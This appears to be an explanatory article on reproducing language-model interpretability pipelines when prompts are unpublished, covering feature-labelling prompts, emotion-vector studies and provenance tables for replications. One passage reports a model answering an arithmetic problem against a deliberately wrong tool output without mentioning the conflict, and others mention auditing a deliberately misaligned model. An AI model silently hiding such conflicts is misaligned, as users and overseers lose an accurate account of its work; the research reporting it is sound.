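# Reproducing interpretability methods when the original prompts are unpublished

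## Where prompts enter an interpretability method

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by looking at its internal workings. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its outputs alone may not show whether it uses biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, two examples given in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. That paper announced a 2023 project to automate interpretability work. Until then, people had mostly inspected a network's components by hand, which is hard to do for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. Researchers now often have a second language model do the inspection, guided by prompts, which are instructions and examples in ordinary text. Papers do not always include these prompts, so anyone who wants to repeat the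 work may have to write substitutes.

### Activations, features and steering vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activations*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, writes the activation at one layer and one token as a vector $h$ with $d$ entries.

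Single neurons are awkward to study because, on the usual view, many of them respond in quite different contexts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to one recognisable property of the text, such as a topic, a tone or a grammatical form. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that learns such directions without labelled examples. Its encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z = E(h)$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder turns $z$ into an approximation $\hat{h} = D(z)$, which training pushes towards $h$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The field's working assumption is that this separates what the model has mixed together, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out.

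A *steering vector* $v$ is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations $h$ during generation to change what it writes. The activations become $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) describes a common way to compute $v$, which is to average the difference in activations between texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not.

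An SAE gives each feature a number and no name. Finding the name is where the second language model comes in.

### One pipeline from start to finish

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the basic loop of explaining a component and then scoring the explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version and is a good worked example because its appendix includes the prompts. The *pipeline*, the whole chain from input texts to reported result, has three steps.

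The team first ran the *subject model*, the model under study, over 10 million tokens from an existing text collection and recorded which SAE features were active on which tokens. This step uses no prompt, but its results depend on the choice of text. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% never activated on this sample, so they could not get descriptions. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

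The next component is the *explainer*, a language model asked to describe what a feature responds to. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70b, an openly available model, 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and a list after each passage gave the activation strengths. The explainer returned a short description, such as "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position" for one feature illustrated in the paper.

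A description can sound right and still be wrong, so the last step tests it on other passages. A *scorer*, also a language model, gets the description and a handful of passages. In what Paulo and colleagues call *detection*, it labels each passage 1 if it thinks the feature is active there and 0 if not. A sentence about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer must decide whether they are the ones on which the feature is active. In both tests, the feature's score is the scorer's accuracy. Bills and colleagues had used a more expensive test, *simulation*, in which the scorer predicts the activation at every token and the score is the correlation with the true values.

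Passages on which a feature is inactive show when a description is too broad, and a varied set of active passages shows when one is too narrow. A 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many false cases as well as every true one. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't".

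One prompt can cover several steps. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to give a feature's description, the type of text that triggers it, and a score in a single reply.

### What a prompt can change

In the example above the texts already existed. In other work a language model writes them, and the instruction for doing so is a *stimulus prompt*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They used 171 emotion words and 100 topics, with 12 stories for each pairing, which comes to about 205,000 stories. They then ran the same model over the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onward. In outline, the vector for an emotion $e$ is

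$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h},$$

where $\bar{h}_e$ is the average over the stories for that emotion and $\bar{h}$ the average across emotions.

The vector $v_e$ includes whatever the stories for one emotion share and the stories for other emotions lack, whether or not it has to do with the emotion. The published stories for "afraid" are full of tight chests and shaking hands. Suppose a replicator's prompt led the model to write characters who announce that they are afraid. The new vector might partly represent the word "afraid". A different stimulus prompt thus changes the data, and can change everything computed from it. Sofroniew and colleagues removed directions of variation that also appear in emotionally neutral transcripts, and they found that the vectors responded to the right emotions in large collections of other documents. Both make it less likely that the vectors are mere artefacts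 of the stories, but a replicator still can't tell how close a vector from differently worded stories would be to the original.

The explainer's prompt can change the labels but not the features, which the SAE has already fixed. Paulo and colleagues give an example in which only the passages in the prompt differ. The explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when given the passages with the strongest activations. When given passages from the whole activation range, it produced a description that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and the narrower one 0.80. For another feature, about food, the strongest passages gave a much better description, so neither selection method is always better. The prompt's wording and layout also matter. *The Importance of Prompt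 Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* found that a more natural format for the explainer's prompt could by itself improve the descriptions.

The scorer's prompt changes the measurement. In the fuzzing prompt of Paulo and colleagues, a passage counts as correct only if *every* marked token fits the description. A replicator might plausibly write "most of the marked tokens" instead. That would be a more lenient test of the same descriptions and passages, but the result would still be called a fuzzing score. The items in the prompt also affect the measurement. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a public set of fuzzing items on which a simple rule that ignored the description did better than the language-model scorers.

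### What "the prompt" consists of

"The prompt is missing" can mean several things, because a model's input is assembled from parts and a paper may publish only some of them.

The *prompt template* is the fixed wording, with slots for whatever varies. Filling the slots gives an *instantiated prompt*, the exact text that the model processes. To test preferences, for instance, Sofroniew and colleagues used a template to ask the model whether it would prefer activity A or activity B. They filled the slots with ordered pairs from a list of 64 activities, which gave 4,032 instantiated prompts. The template would be of little use without the list. They also began the model's reply with an opening bracket so that the next token would be "A" or "B", a step that a reader who knew only the question would probably not think of.

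Chat models usually also take a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions placed before the specific request. The explainer's system prompt in Paulo and colleagues' appendix sets a role ("a meticulous AI researcher"), explains the angle brackets, forbids lists of alternative interpretations and fixes the form of the last line. *Few-shot examples*, which are solved cases for the model to imitate, follow the system prompt. One shows three passages with idioms such as "over the moon" and the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Such an example shows how long and how abstract an answer should be, which the instructions leave vague. Special markers, which differ between models, separate the user's turns from the model's.

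*Decoding settings* are separate from the prompt text and control how the model chooses each token from its probabilities. The best known is temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next token, and higher values make the choice more random. One of the tests used by Paulo and colleagues scores a description of a feature by the effect of intervening on that feature. For each starting prompt, the subject model generated two texts at temperature 1, one with the intervention and one without, so two runs with identical prompts can give different scores.

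Even published prompts contain details that a replicator would be unlikely to guess. Under the detection prompt in the same appendix, the model should return a 1 if the sentence "is correctly labeled", although passages in the detection test carry no labels; the phrase seems to come from the fuzzing prompt. Elsewhere, an example passage about the Antichrist contains the words "the leading latent". "Latent" is the paper's term for an SAE feature, and the passage presumably read "the leading feature" until someone replaced "feature" with "latent" throughout. If so, the printed prompt differs slightly from the one the team ran. The team released its code, so a replicator can check, but without the code they would have to rely on the printed version.

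Prompts are usually not first drafts. The contributions statement of Bills and colleagues credits two of them with running many experiments to arrive at the final prompts and scoring parameters. Paulo and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have written better descriptions if they had optimised their prompts for it. An unpublished prompt may therefore be the result of many experiments and tuned to one model, and the record of those experiments is usually unpublished too.

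### What counts as repeating the work

Fields use the established terms for repeating a study in conflicting ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, defines the terms in *Artifact Review and Badging* by who does the work and with what materials. *Repeatability* means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. *Reproducibility* means that an independent group can get the same result with the original author's artifacts (software, scripts and data). *Replicability* means that an independent group can get the same result with artifacts it developed completely independently.

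In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to agree with usage outside computing (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Readers of older papers therefore need to know which convention each paper follows. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) describes several, including the geophysicist Jon Claerbout's, which dates from the early 1990s, and one that Steven Goodman and colleagues proposed in 2016 to avoid the confusion.

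| Who repeats the study, and with what | ACM since 2020 | ACM before 2020 | Claerbout | Goodman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same team, its own materials | Repeatability | Repeatability | no term | no term |
| Another team, the author's materials | Reproducibility | Replicability | Reproducibility | Methods reproducibility |
| Another team, its own materials | Replicability | Reproducibility | Replicability | Results reproducibility |

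A study with a reconstructed prompt, written by the replicator to replace the missing original, falls between the last two rows because the prompt is new, though the subject model, the SAE and the texts may all be the author's. Plesser mentions a similar case from a 2016 paper on these definitions. An independent group received incomplete data and code, wrote new code and recovered the original results. The paper said that the new code "reproduced" them, but then acknowledged that this did not meet its own definition of reproducibility.

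Psychologists classify replications differently, by the replicator's intent. In *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Earp and Trafimow (2015) define a *direct replication* as an experiment meant to check a particular finding by staying as similar to the original as possible, with only unavoidable changes. In a *conceptual replication*, the researcher deliberately alters parts of the experiment to test whether the phenomenon holds up under other conditions. Earp and Trafimow add that the distinction is not absolute. Someone who reconstructs a prompt is attempting a direct replication but has to alter part of the experiment, as in a conceptual replication, without being able to say how large the change is.

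Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, reject the division. They argue that no replication is exact, and that the test is whether any outcome, favourable or not, would count as evidence about the original claim. By that test, similar procedures are valuable mainly when nobody knows which details matter. One of their examples is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which showed that nerves can act on the heart by releasing a chemical. Loewi and others later failed to repeat it because they used summer frogs, whose hearts are much less sensitive to the chemical than those of the winter frogs in the original experiment.

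An unpublished prompt may matter a great deal or hardly at all. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that other choices in the pipeline changed scores more than the design of the SAE did, so some caution is warranted. The reported result is $R = f(M, D, p)$, where $M$ is the subject model, $D$ the existing data and $p$ all the prompts and their settings. A replicator who has the same model and data but must write new prompts and settings, $p'$, computes $f(M, D, p')$. That is a different procedure, and because $p$ is unpublished, nobody outside the original team can say how different.

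## Confirming that the prompt is missing

A prompt that is missing from a paper's main text may still be public, because authors also put prompts in appendices, figure captions, web pages and code. A replicator who overlooks one may spend days writing a substitute and may wrongly tell readers that the original team withheld the prompt. Replication therefore starts with listing the prompts in the pipeline and searching for each one, since most pipelines have several and authors often publish only some of them.

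### Listing what to look for

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE, a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in a language model and tests explanations for it by editing the user's prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small function in 26 of 30 responses. After the pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

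The paper presents CHIVE as four stages, which might suggest four prompts. The appendices describe at least nine kinds of call to a language model. Separate calls

- screen responses for odd behaviour,
- run the experiments,
- answer a yes/no question about each response,
- judge the finished investigation,
- pick experiments for the evaluation set,
- describe each edit,
- rate how concrete the explanation is,
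- repeat the edit to see whether the effect returns, and
- predict the outcome.

In CHIVE, the agent that runs the experiments has two system prompts, a thorough one for evaluation data and a lighter one for training data. Each call to the screener also includes five solved examples drawn from a pool of 185. There is therefore no single answer to whether the CHIVE prompt is public. A useful checklist has one entry per call, covering every part of the prompt, the decoding settings and the exact model version.

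### The search order

It makes sense to begin with the places that are cheap to check and closest to the reported results.

1. Read every version of the paper. A preprint can go through several revisions, and a conference version may lack an appendix that the preprint has. Companion posts count as well. The blog post on CHIVE contains no prompts but links to the paper and the code. EleutherAI's post on its own pipeline gives a detail that a replicator needs even with the template in hand: each detection call shows the scorer a random mix of five passages.

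2. Read the appendices, footnotes and figure captions in full. One figure in the CHIVE paper shows a follow-up question that ends "Answer Yes or No only." The caption explains that the figure simplifies the format and that the exact wording is in two appendices. The exact template is quite different. It gives the baseline rate of the behaviour and asks whether the edit would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points.

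3. Open web articles in a browser and click on everything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into a text description and another to turn the description back into the activation. Their article has a set of cards, one for each evaluation, and readers see a sample prompt only when they click on a card. A printout or a plain-text copy may lose this material.

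4. Search the code repository and its history. Code often assembles a prompt from pieces, so it is safer to run the code and print the result than to copy one string from a file. One public fork of OpenAI's neuron-explanation code adds an option that does this. Commits from around the publication date matter most, since someone may have edited the prompt later. The public code may also differ from the code behind the paper. The credits of OpenAI's paper name one person as creator of "the open source version" and two others as having set up the initial codebase. The announcement adds that the released code uses models available to the public.

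5. Follow references to earlier papers by the same group. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models, and reused the automated pipeline from the group's previous paper. Reused prompts can change on the way, though. For one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a grading prompt from earlier work and added a clause, because the old version gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. A replicator who found only the old version would probably grade too harshly.

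6. Look at papers by later users of the method. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) ran CHIVE on a new subject model, Qwen3.6-27B, and names the Claude model behind each main step. Some settings differ from the original. It counted an edit as having little effect if the rate moved by at most 10 percentage points, for example, where Karvonen and colleagues had allowed 15. Such a paper can show where to look, but it is weak evidence of what the original team ran.

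7. Write to the authors. This comes last because it takes up their time and because a precise request is easier to answer. It should name the call, ask for the exact text, model version and settings, and ask whether the public code matches the run in the paper. Silence proves little, since the person who wrote the prompt may have changed jobs and lost access to it.

A published prompt does not always show exactly what the team ran. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The reward coefficient is 0.2 in the printed prompt but 1 in a sentence in the appendix. According to the same passage, changing the coefficient can dramatically change how often the model gives an even number. The team also found that the result depended on sampling parameters and apparently could not replicate it through Anthropic's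 public interface. When a prompt appears in several places, it is worth comparing them all.

### What six pipelines publish

The table shows the results of this search for six well-known pipelines. "In part" covers prompts that the authors describe but don't quote, and prompts with a piece removed. The table has no column for prompts that are neither quoted nor described, because there is no certain case among the six.

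| Pipeline | Prompts published in full | Prompts published in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Explainer and scorer, through the released code | None identified |
| Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, 2023 | None identified | Explainer and scorer, described in an appendix |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | The rubric for rating passages | Explainer and scorer, by reference to the one-layer study |
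| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 (EleutherAI) | Explainer, detection and fuzzing | None identified |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026 | The prompts for training and running the autoencoder, the auditing agent's instructions and the main graders | One system prompt, redacted and summarised |
| Karvonen and colleagues, 2026 | The template for the claims that the predictor judges | Screener, experimenting agent and judge, described in the paper; the team also released its code |

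Templeton and colleagues reused the pipeline from the 2023 one-layer study, whose appendix describes the prompt in detail. For each feature, the explainer, Claude 2, received 49 passages: ten with the strongest activations, two from each of twelve weaker activation ranges, five chosen at random, and ten in which the same tokens appeared in other contexts. The prompt also included eight worked examples with written reasoning and an instruction to be succinct. A replicator could build a similar prompt from this description but would have to invent the wording and choose the eight examples, which may affect the style of every label.

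The CHIVE paper quotes a template that readers could have guessed fairly easily, but only describes the prompts that would be hard to guess. Karvonen and colleagues report that screening took more manual effort than any other stage. When they gave the screener only a rubric, it returned uninteresting behaviours without enough variety, so they developed the prompt and its examples over many rounds of reading what it flagged. Someone who wrote a screener from the description of the rubric would start roughly where the team's first attempt failed, so the repository is much more important here than the paper.

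These six papers don't represent the field well. They are prominent and come from only three organisations, all with the staff to prepare code and long appendices, while a small team's paper may have neither.

### How common omission is elsewhere

In the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction, *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at CHI, the field's main conference. It found that 59 papers, or 40.41%, released no prompts. Since 59 is 40.41% of 146, the percentage probably excludes seven papers that had no prompts to release, such as interview studies with users.

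*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examines 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences. Most of the items it classifies as essential to report appeared in only 51 to 66% of the papers, while 69.58% of papers gave their prompts word for word. Although 92.31% named the model, only 16.43% gave the exact version, by which Korn and colleagues mean a dated snapshot and not a label such as "gpt-3.5". A replicator of many of these papers would therefore have the exact prompt but not the exact model version.

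A prompt described as printed word for word may also be incomplete. Korn and colleagues used language models to filter papers for their review, and they print the system prompt with a placeholder that describes the four solved examples instead of the examples themselves. A replicator would look next in the team's replication package.

There is no known equivalent count for interpretability. Applying one of these percentages to it would be risky because the fields differ in ways that could make the true figure higher or lower. Many interpretability papers are web articles with no page limit, which leaves room for prompts. But many also come from companies, and Pang and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,979 language-model papers in which industry papers tended to be less open about models, data and methods.

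### Why authors leave prompts out

Authors seldom explain why they left out a particular prompt, so the reasons have to be partly inferred. Four seem plausible.

Templeton and colleagues say they did not report Claude 3 Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots because the model is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. They don't include prompts among their examples of withheld details, and it is hard to see what a labelling prompt would reveal about how a company built its model. Two years later, Anthropic researchers published the main prompts for an autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, which is also proprietary. System prompts can be more sensitive. In a case study on tool use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues redacted the system prompt and summarised it instead. According to their summary, the prompt described the tool's outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons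 and told the model to report results accurately. Readers can follow the experiment from that summary but can't rerun it.

A better argument for secrecy is that publication can spoil a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a deliberately misaligned model from an earlier paper, and they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it had no knowledge of that paper. Later models may well learn about any test that researchers describe in public. This is a reason to withhold a test's answers or share them only on request, but it is a weak reason to withhold an explainer's prompt, which contains no answers.

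Some prompts contain private data that researchers cannot release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, applied their method to conversations with real users and to internal coding sessions. Authors can still publish the prompt template with the slot for private data left empty. They can also add one example that is safe to show, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their claim template. CHIVE largely avoided the problem by drawing mostly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots.

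The prompt for CHIVE's judge is about 42,000 tokens long, far too long for a paper. Most of that is presumably the record of the investigation under review, and the fixed instructions are much shorter. Page limits may well affect what authors report. Korn and colleagues excluded journal articles from their review partly because the greater length might lead to different reporting habits. Length can explain why a prompt is missing from a paper, but since a repository has no page limit, it can't explain why the prompt is missing altogether.

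Authors may regard their prompts as incidental. The software engineering figures are consistent with this. Only 23.43% of the papers listed prompting among the threats to the validity of their results, and 53.5% gave no sign that the authors had refined their prompts.

Evidence from interpretability suggests that changing a prompt can affect results. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* reports that a more natural prompt format improved the explanations and greatly reduced the computation needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction.

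Their autoencoder is an even clearer case. Before the main training, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of texts and trained the describing model to imitate them. The summaries were short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and this style persisted through all later training, although nothing in the main objective required it. The team acknowledges that the summarising prompt introduces unknown biases. Because they published the prompt, other researchers can look for those biases.

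### When a missing prompt matters less

How much an omission costs depends on what the prompt did. In some methods the main result comes from a calculation, and a language model supplies only the labels. Circuit tracing is a good example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its outputs. For a given input, the method estimates how strongly each active feature influences other features and the output, and it presents the result as a network called an attribution graph. In outline, the influence of feature $s$ on a later quantity $t$ is

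$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, \frac{\partial t}{\partial a_s},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the feature and the derivative measures how much $t$ would change with it. An explainer's prompt appears nowhere in this formula. Two teams with the same model, features, input and settings should get the same numbers, apart from rounding.

Labels matter when someone interprets the graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude Opus 4.6 handled an arithmetic problem it had to solve with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature labelled "ends in 91", from the model's own earlier calculation, outweighed one labelled "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

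If the labels had come from an explainer whose prompt was lost, a replicator could still calculate that one numbered feature outweighed another. They would need new labels to conclude that the model relied more on its own arithmetic than on the tool, but they could easily check these against the texts on which each feature is active. A label such as "deception" would be much harder to check, so a conclusion based on it would depend more on the missing prompt.

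Outsiders cannot run the calculation on Claude 3.5 Haiku, even if they have every prompt, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They can run it on an open-weight model for which suitable features exist.

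## Recording what is known, inferred and chosen

After the search, a replicator can use a *provenance table* to record where each part of the pipeline came from. The table has a row for each design choice and states whether the replicator took the value from the paper, inferred it from something in the paper, or chose it because the paper gave no indication. Without this record, readers can't tell how much of a result depends on the replicator's guesses, and the replicator may forget after a few months.

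The emotion-concepts study by Sofroniew and colleagues is a useful case because several people tried to repeat it within months, and two of them published tables of this kind. The study includes its main prompts, so it is only a partial example of the problem, but the replicators still had a lot to fill in.

### What the study published and what it left out

Anthropic published the study in April 2026. The appendix prints the 171 emotion words, the 100 topics, and the prompt templates for the stories and the neutral dialogues. The story template includes instructions never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the feeling only through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. The appendix also has five sample stories for each of 12 emotions and the full list of 64 activities from the preference test.

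Anthropic did not release the code, the 205,200 stories, or the neutral transcripts it used to remove unrelated variation from the emotion vectors, or say how many neutral transcripts there were. Most of the study's analyses use a layer "about two-thirds of the way through the model", but outsiders don't know how many layers Claude Sonnet 4.5 has.

Even the printed story prompt leaves some choices open. It has a slot for the number of stories per request, but the study gives only the total of 12 for each pairing of topic and emotion. The number per request could matter because the prompt asks the model to vary its phrasing and mix first-person and third-person narration across the stories, which it can do only for stories it writes in the same reply. The appendix also gives no temperature for this step.

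The preference test has gaps in its arithmetic. The model chose between activities in pairs, and the team turned the choices into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. In the usual form of Elo, each comparison changes an activity's rating $R$ by

$$\Delta R = K(S - E),$$

where $S$ is the outcome, $E$ is the outcome that the current ratings predict, and $K$ is a constant that sets the size of the step. If the calculation stops before the ratings settle, $K$ and the number of passes through the comparisons affect how far apart the scores end up. The study gives neither.

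### Hollowell's three labels

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the part of the study that describes how the emotion vectors relate to one another, but not the steering experiments. Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, which has not had the training that turns a model into an assistant.

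Hollowell's table uses three labels, which correspond roughly to taken, inferred and chosen. "Inherited" marks a value that Hollowell took directly from the original, such as the emotion words, the story prompt and the rule of averaging activations from the 50th token onward. "Target inherited" means that the original gives a criterion that the replicator has to turn into a value. For example, "about two-thirds of the way through" became layer 31 of Gemma's 46. "Ours" marks a step that the original describes but doesn't fully specify, which Hollowell settled by a stated rule.

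Some rows need more than one label because their parts have different origins. In the row on removing unrelated variation, the table lists the procedure and its threshold as inherited, the neutral dialogues as reconstructed, and the layer-by-layer calculation as Hollowell's own.

A prompt can be labelled "inherited" even when its output cannot. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from the published prompt, so the design and the model match the original but the texts differ. Hollowell then read 300 of the stories, ten for each of 30 emotions, the same number the original team checked, and found the intended emotion clear in 298. Hollowell was the only reader, so agreement between readers was not measured.

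Hollowell also did not adjust any inherited choice to bring Gemma's results closer to Claude's, a rule that a provenance table can't enforce by itself. For example, in the original, about 27% of the variation among the emotion vectors lies along a single main direction. In Gemma this share is also about 27% in layers 27 to 34, but it reaches 43% at layer 10. Someone who tried every layer and reported the closest match would have found agreement partly by searching for it. Hollowell had already fixed layer 31 using the two-thirds rule, so the agreement there is real evidence.

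### What Hollowell found

The main direction comes from principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the direction along which a set of vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. In the original study, the first component roughly tracked valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second tracked arousal (how intense it is). Both teams compared the components with a 1977 study's human ratings, which cover 45 of the 171 words.

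| Measure | Sofroniew and colleagues | Hollowell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Share of variance, second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of the first component with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second component with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Numbers taken from the original paper need a note of their source. The caption of one chart gives the two shares as 26% and 15%, but the axis labels give 27% and 14%. Hollowell used the axis labels and explained why. The discrepancy is harmless here, but picking whichever number was closer to the replication's result, without recording the choice, would have made the match look slightly better than it was.

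Hollowell concludes that valence replicated best and arousal worst, though a reader going by the table alone would probably say the reverse. The two valence correlations differ by 0.09, but with only 45 words, the 95% interval around Hollowell's figure is wide (0.54 to 0.85) and includes the original's 0.81. The valence pattern also held across many layers and with smaller sets of emotions.

Arousal failed that last test. When Hollowell recalculated the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. The correlation changed sign several times in the earlier layers and stayed positive only from layer 27. Hollowell had required each axis to be stable across layers and emotion-set sizes, so arousal does not count as replicated despite the near-identical number.

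The original might not meet this strict standard either, since Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that arousal was spread over the second and third components, depending on the layer. "Not replicated" here means that Gemma failed a test that nobody has reported running on Claude. Hollowell set no numerical thresholds in advance, so how close a result had to be was also a matter of judgement.

The arousal figure depends especially on one row of the table. The original doesn't fully specify whether the team calculated the components from all 171 vectors and then looked at the 45 rated words, or calculated them from the 45 alone. Hollowell used all 171, labelled the choice "ours", and noted that it replaced an earlier version that had used the 45. With the earlier version, the match on arousal would have disappeared. The original's wording favours the later choice, and Hollowell states that none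 of these decisions were tuned on Gemma's results. Still, a date beside each change would let readers check the order of events.

### Hong's side-by-side table

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) covered a different part of the study, including the preference test and the steering experiment. The subject model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model from Meta. Hong's table has columns for the original, the reproduction and whether the two match. Hong marked six details as absent from the original and filled in each with a default.

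| Detail | What the study states | Hong's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutral transcripts | "A set" | 200 |
| The constant $K$ in the Elo scores | Nothing | 32 |
| Passes through the comparisons | Nothing | 10, or fewer if the scores settle |
| Division of activities into steered and control groups | Two equal groups | Alternate activities within each category |
| Layers for steering | The middle layers that the team had used for measurement | Layer 21 of 32 only |
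| Tokens for steering | The tokens of the steered activities | Approximate positions worked out from character counts |

The steering experiment tests whether emotion vectors influence the model's preferences or only correlate with them. The researcher adds an emotion vector to the activations on half of the activities, recalculates the Elo scores, and records the average change. The final figure is the correlation, across 35 emotions, between how closely each emotion's activation tracked the model's preferences without steering and how much steering with that emotion's vector raised the Elo scores.

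Sofroniew and colleagues found a correlation of +0.85, so vectors that went with liked activities also tended to make activities more liked. Hong found a stronger correlation in the opposite direction, −0.962, but the effects were tiny. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points on average in the original and raised them by 0.7 in Hong's version.

Hong attributes the reversed sign to Llama's behaviour and rules out a bug, but five of the six defaults in the table enter this calculation, which is a reason for caution. Hong names the Elo settings as probably the most important gap because they affect the range of the scores, but later attributes Llama's narrow range to its weaker preferences. In support, Hong cites a range 3.6 times as wide for Claude, but this figure compares Claude's scores for single activities with Llama's averages for whole categories. On Hong's own charts, Llama's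 scores for single activities run from about 400 to 1,600, so Claude's range is closer to twice as wide. Changing $K$ would be an easy check because it can use the saved comparisons without rerunning the model.

### Rows that match in number only

Hong's table lists 171 emotions for both the original and the reproduction and marks them as a match, but the two lists contain different words. The six emotions that Hong reports as most strongly related to Llama's preferences, in either direction, include "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted", which aren't in the original's published list. Any replicator could accidentally record a match this way by comparing only the number of emotions, even when the full list is available. It isn't clear from the report how many words differ.

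The row for the steered emotions has the same problem. Both studies used 35 emotions, and Hong marks the row as a match. But Sofroniew and colleagues chose emotions that covered the range from negative to positive correlations with preference, whereas Hong took the 35 with the strongest correlations in either direction. Leaving out the middle of the range tends to make a correlation look stronger, which may partly explain why Hong's figure is larger in magnitude than the original.

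Hong's table also has no row for the model that wrote the stories. According to the report, generating them took about 16 hours on two graphics processors, so the writer was apparently Llama itself. In the original, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the writer and the subject model. A replicator who changes the subject must either keep Sonnet 4.5 as the writer, as Hollowell did, or have the new subject read its own stories, as Hong apparently did. Hollowell argues that the second option mixes up what a model writes with how it represents what it reads.

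Some evidence suggests that the choice of model to write the stories affects the results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write stories from effectively the same published prompt. Each model then read both sets. The arousal correlation never rose above 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but went above 0.4 in both with Gemma's. The exact values may not be reliable, because each set had nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original. Still, the result changed with the writing model while the prompt stayed effectively the same, which is enough to justify giving the writing model a separate row.

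### Counting Hong's passes

The original study set no pass marks, so Hong wrote eleven criteria with a threshold for each. According to Hong's abstract, 9 of the 11 passed. The introduction and Hong's blog post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, repeat this count but add that only the eleventh criterion failed, which would mean 10 passed. The full table of criteria also shows 10 passes, with only the eleventh failing.

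The report doesn't explain the 9, but the number may be left over from an earlier draft. Two footnotes describe checks that failed at first but passed after corrections to the code. In one, the program looked for emotion words without the leading space that Llama's vocabulary usually attaches to a word. The number of successes rose from 9 to 57 once the program accepted words with or without the space. In the other, the program used an outdated list of positive and negative emotions. Someone who counted after one correction and before the other would have got 9.

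A stricter reading would also give 9. The tenth criterion requires the steering correlation to exceed 0.4 in absolute value, so a result of −0.962 passes even though it is the opposite of what the original found. If the criterion had required a positive correlation, it would have failed along with the eleventh, which checks the direction of each emotion's effect.

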